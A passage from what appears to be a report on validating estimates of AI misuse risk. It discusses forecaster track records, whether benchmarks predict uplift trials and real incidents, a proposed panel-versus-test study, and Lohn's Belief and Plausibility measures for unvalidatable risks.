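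The correlations show only that the better short-run forecasters didn't lean towards either high or low estimates of long-run risk. Those forecasters might still be better at judging long-run risk, but nobody can tell until there are outcomes to compare with their estimates. In the meantime, giving them more weight would produce much the same overall estimate, as with the Active Site forecasters.

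The tournament could also have missed a weak relationship, because scores on a few dozen questions depend partly on luck. If lasting skill explained 30% of the differences between participants' scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.16. In a sample of 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, when the institute plans to test whether forecasters who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over five to eight. Organisers of misuse panels could prepare for a similar test by asking for forecasts of the same quantity one, three and ten years ahead. If the accuracy ranking of forecasters changed completely between the one-year and three-year questions, there would be little reason to rely on their records when judging their estimates of risks decades away.

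### Do the tests predict anything?

Tests need validating too. A benchmark is useful evidence of misuse potential if its scores predict the results of uplift trials, and a trial is useful if it predicts what people do outside the laboratory. If AI is causing harm in the real world, incident records should eventually reflect it. Researchers have measured how benchmark scores relate to users' results in a few fields, but these relationships are otherwise mostly untested.

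The clearest measurement comes from a medical study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in which Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of patients and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three language models or their usual sources. Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high for people using their usual sources.

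Bean and colleagues then compared the users' results with the models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics. Across 30 combinations of model and scenario, the two were largely uncorrelated. Because the study included only three models, it is better evidence on whether a benchmark can predict which problems users will struggle with than on whether it can predict which model will help them most. The transcripts suggest that the benchmark failed partly because exam questions supply all the important information, while users often don't. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left some of it out. Users also often failed to use a correct suggestion that the model had made.

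Having a language model play the user is a poor substitute for a trial with real people, even if it saves money. When Bean and colleagues tried it, the simulated users did better than the real ones, and the two groups' results were only weakly correlated.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks with one of 13 models or with none. Each additional year of model progress reduced the time they took by about 8%. The quality of the models' own work rose steadily with the computing power used to train them, but the quality of what people produced with them stayed flat. A benchmark that tracks model progress might therefore predict how much time a user saves but not how good the result is. For misuse, it matters whether an attacker is limited by time or by the quality of the result. The participants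 used a simple chat window with few tools, so results might differ with newer AI agents.

The evidence in biology is much more limited. Participants in the Active Site trial could switch between several models, so it can't show whether a higher-scoring model gives more help. Anthropic's repeated trials come closer to showing this. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), experts in those trials wrote protocols that scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calls such trials the most relevant available indicator of biological risk, but notes that they aren't standardised and outsiders can't replicate them.

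Researchers have only recently received substantial funding to study directly how benchmark scores track real laboratory capability. The UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) announces a grant to Stephen Turner and colleagues for this work. If the relation is strong, evaluators will need fewer trials. That would help because, as *BioTIER* (2026) points out, uplift studies are too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests of the models themselves.

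Nobody appears to have measured whether biological uplift trials predict misuse outside the laboratory, and a direct study would be unethical. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that no benchmark, however well designed, can show that a stand-in outcome resembles the real one. Researchers could study harmless equivalents, such as whether a trial's results predict how much AI helps new students in ordinary laboratory courses. This would still leave out important differences between trials and real misuse. For example, Active Site's participants worked alone and couldn't message anyone, whereas an organised group can pool its skills and equipment.

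Incident records are more promising for cyberattacks, because there are enough attacks to count. Suppose a risk model predicts that a new AI system will raise the number of successful attacks on small businesses from 1,000 to 1,100 a year. If attacks are independent, chance typically moves the yearly number by about 32, so a rise of 100 would stand out. But a 10% increase in the share of victims who report attacks would produce the same rise in the records, and better defences could hide a real effect. The records would be stronger evidence for the model if attacks rose mainly in the categories where it had predicted AI would help attackers most.

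### A joint study

A single study could compare an expert panel with a capability test by checking how well each predicts the results of the same later trial. Computer security would be a good field to start with, because participants can attempt a realistic task in days instead of weeks. They would try to break into practice networks that have active defenders but no connection to the internet.

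The study could work as follows:

1. In the first wave, researchers run the realistic trial with four existing AI systems. They assign 200 people to each system and 400 to work without AI, and everyone attempts the same five tasks.
2. The researchers publish the results, so that both the panel and the testers can learn from them.
3. They choose four newer systems, including at least one that is likely to set a record, and hold back the results of all tests on these systems from the panel.
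4. The panel reads the developers' documents and predicts how much each new system will help on each task.
5. The testers run a benchmark and a short, simple uplift trial. They convert the results into predictions with a formula fitted to the first wave.
6. Both register their predictions, with 90% ranges, before the second wave of the realistic trial begins.

Each wave needs 1,200 people, about as many as Bean and colleagues recruited. A second panel could see the test results as well, which would show whether experts add anything to the formula.

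The main outcome would be the share of people who complete a task with a given system minus the share who complete it without AI. This difference can be negative, as it would have been for medical conditions in Bean and colleagues' study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore avoids "uplift" as its main term, since the word implies an improvement. If 30% succeed without AI and 40% with it, the measured gain of 10 points would have a 95% interval of about plus or minus 8 points. This noise would increase the apparent errors of both the panel and the tests, so it wouldn't systematically bias the comparison towards either.

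The researchers should decide beforehand what would justify replacing the test with a panel. Reasonable conditions for the 20 predictions, one for each combination of new system and task, might be:

- The panel's average error is at most 5 percentage points larger than the tests', and the 95% interval for the difference excludes anything worse.
- At least 16 of the panel's 90% ranges contain the measured result. If the results were independent, a well-calibrated panel would fall short of this only about 4% of the time.
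- The panel never underestimates a gain by more than 15 points.
- Both methods predict better than a simple rule that assumes every new system will help as much as the average system in the first wave.

Finding no significant difference between the panel and the tests wouldn't be enough, because a small study can easily miss a large difference. The rule about underestimates is needed because a panel could be accurate on average and still underestimate one dangerous system. The comparison with a simple rule checks whether the tests themselves predict anything, since if they don't, a panel that does only as well has no value as a substitute.

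A panel that met all the conditions could reasonably stand in for those tests on similar systems, tasks and users. Permission to use it this way should expire, perhaps after a year or when a system much more capable than those in the study appears. A biological version of the study would take longer and need more detailed outcome measures. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring separately how well people find information, plan, troubleshoot, do the physical work and recover from failures, and reporting results for different kinds of user. A panel might accurately predict how much a system helps with planning but misjudge how much it helps with the physical work.

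### When nothing can validate the estimate

No joint study could check an estimate of how many people want to start an epidemic, or of the total risk that they will succeed. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability is misleading in such cases because it mixes randomness with ignorance.

Lohn uses a six-sided die to show how the same evidence can give three correct answers to different questions. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You can be sure of a star on only one side in six, so the evidence supports a star with a strength of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have a star, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability of a star is 1/3.

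For a catastrophe, Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and probability is C / (C + N). Two experts who both put the risk of an epidemic at 0.3% could then hold very different views:

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
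|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with full knowledge | 0.3% | 99.7% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Expert with almost none | 0.003% | 0.997% | 99% | 0.3% | 99% |

A regulator who heard only "0.3%" from both experts would not know that the second was mostly guessing. Conversely, Lohn shows that two groups whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 could have the same Belief in a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn would therefore still ask for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event.

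Lohn acknowledges that these numbers are no easier to validate than probabilities, and they are also hard to combine. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both leave the remainder unassigned because they don't know what will happen, their combined Belief is 32%. If both instead assign the remainder to there being no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on how the analyst handles the conflict between them. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming and accepts that probability may turn out to be the best tool.

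A simpler alternative is to report a range, such as 0.3% to 1.5%, without claiming that any figure within it is more likely than another. This is enough for some decisions, although the usual objection is that decisions need weights. Suppose an epidemic would do $1 trillion of damage, and a safeguard would cut the risk by a tenth. The safeguard would prevent an average of $300 million of damage a year if the annual risk is 0.3%, and $1.5 billion if it is 1.5%. If it costs $100 million a year, it is worth buying at either figure, so the decision needs no weights. If it costs $1 billion a year, it is worth buying only if the risk is above 1%. If 0.3% and 1.5% were the only possible figures, the higher one would need a weight of more than 58% to justify buying it.

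A regulator that refuses to choose a weight must still decide whether to require the safeguard. Acting on Plausibility alone would be worse, since almost any disaster that experts know little about has a Plausibility close to 100%, and a regulator can't pay for every precaution. When nobody can validate the estimate, the regulator can at least publish the break-even figure of 1% beside the range. Critics can then argue about whether the risk is above or below 1%, which is easier than estimating the risk itself.
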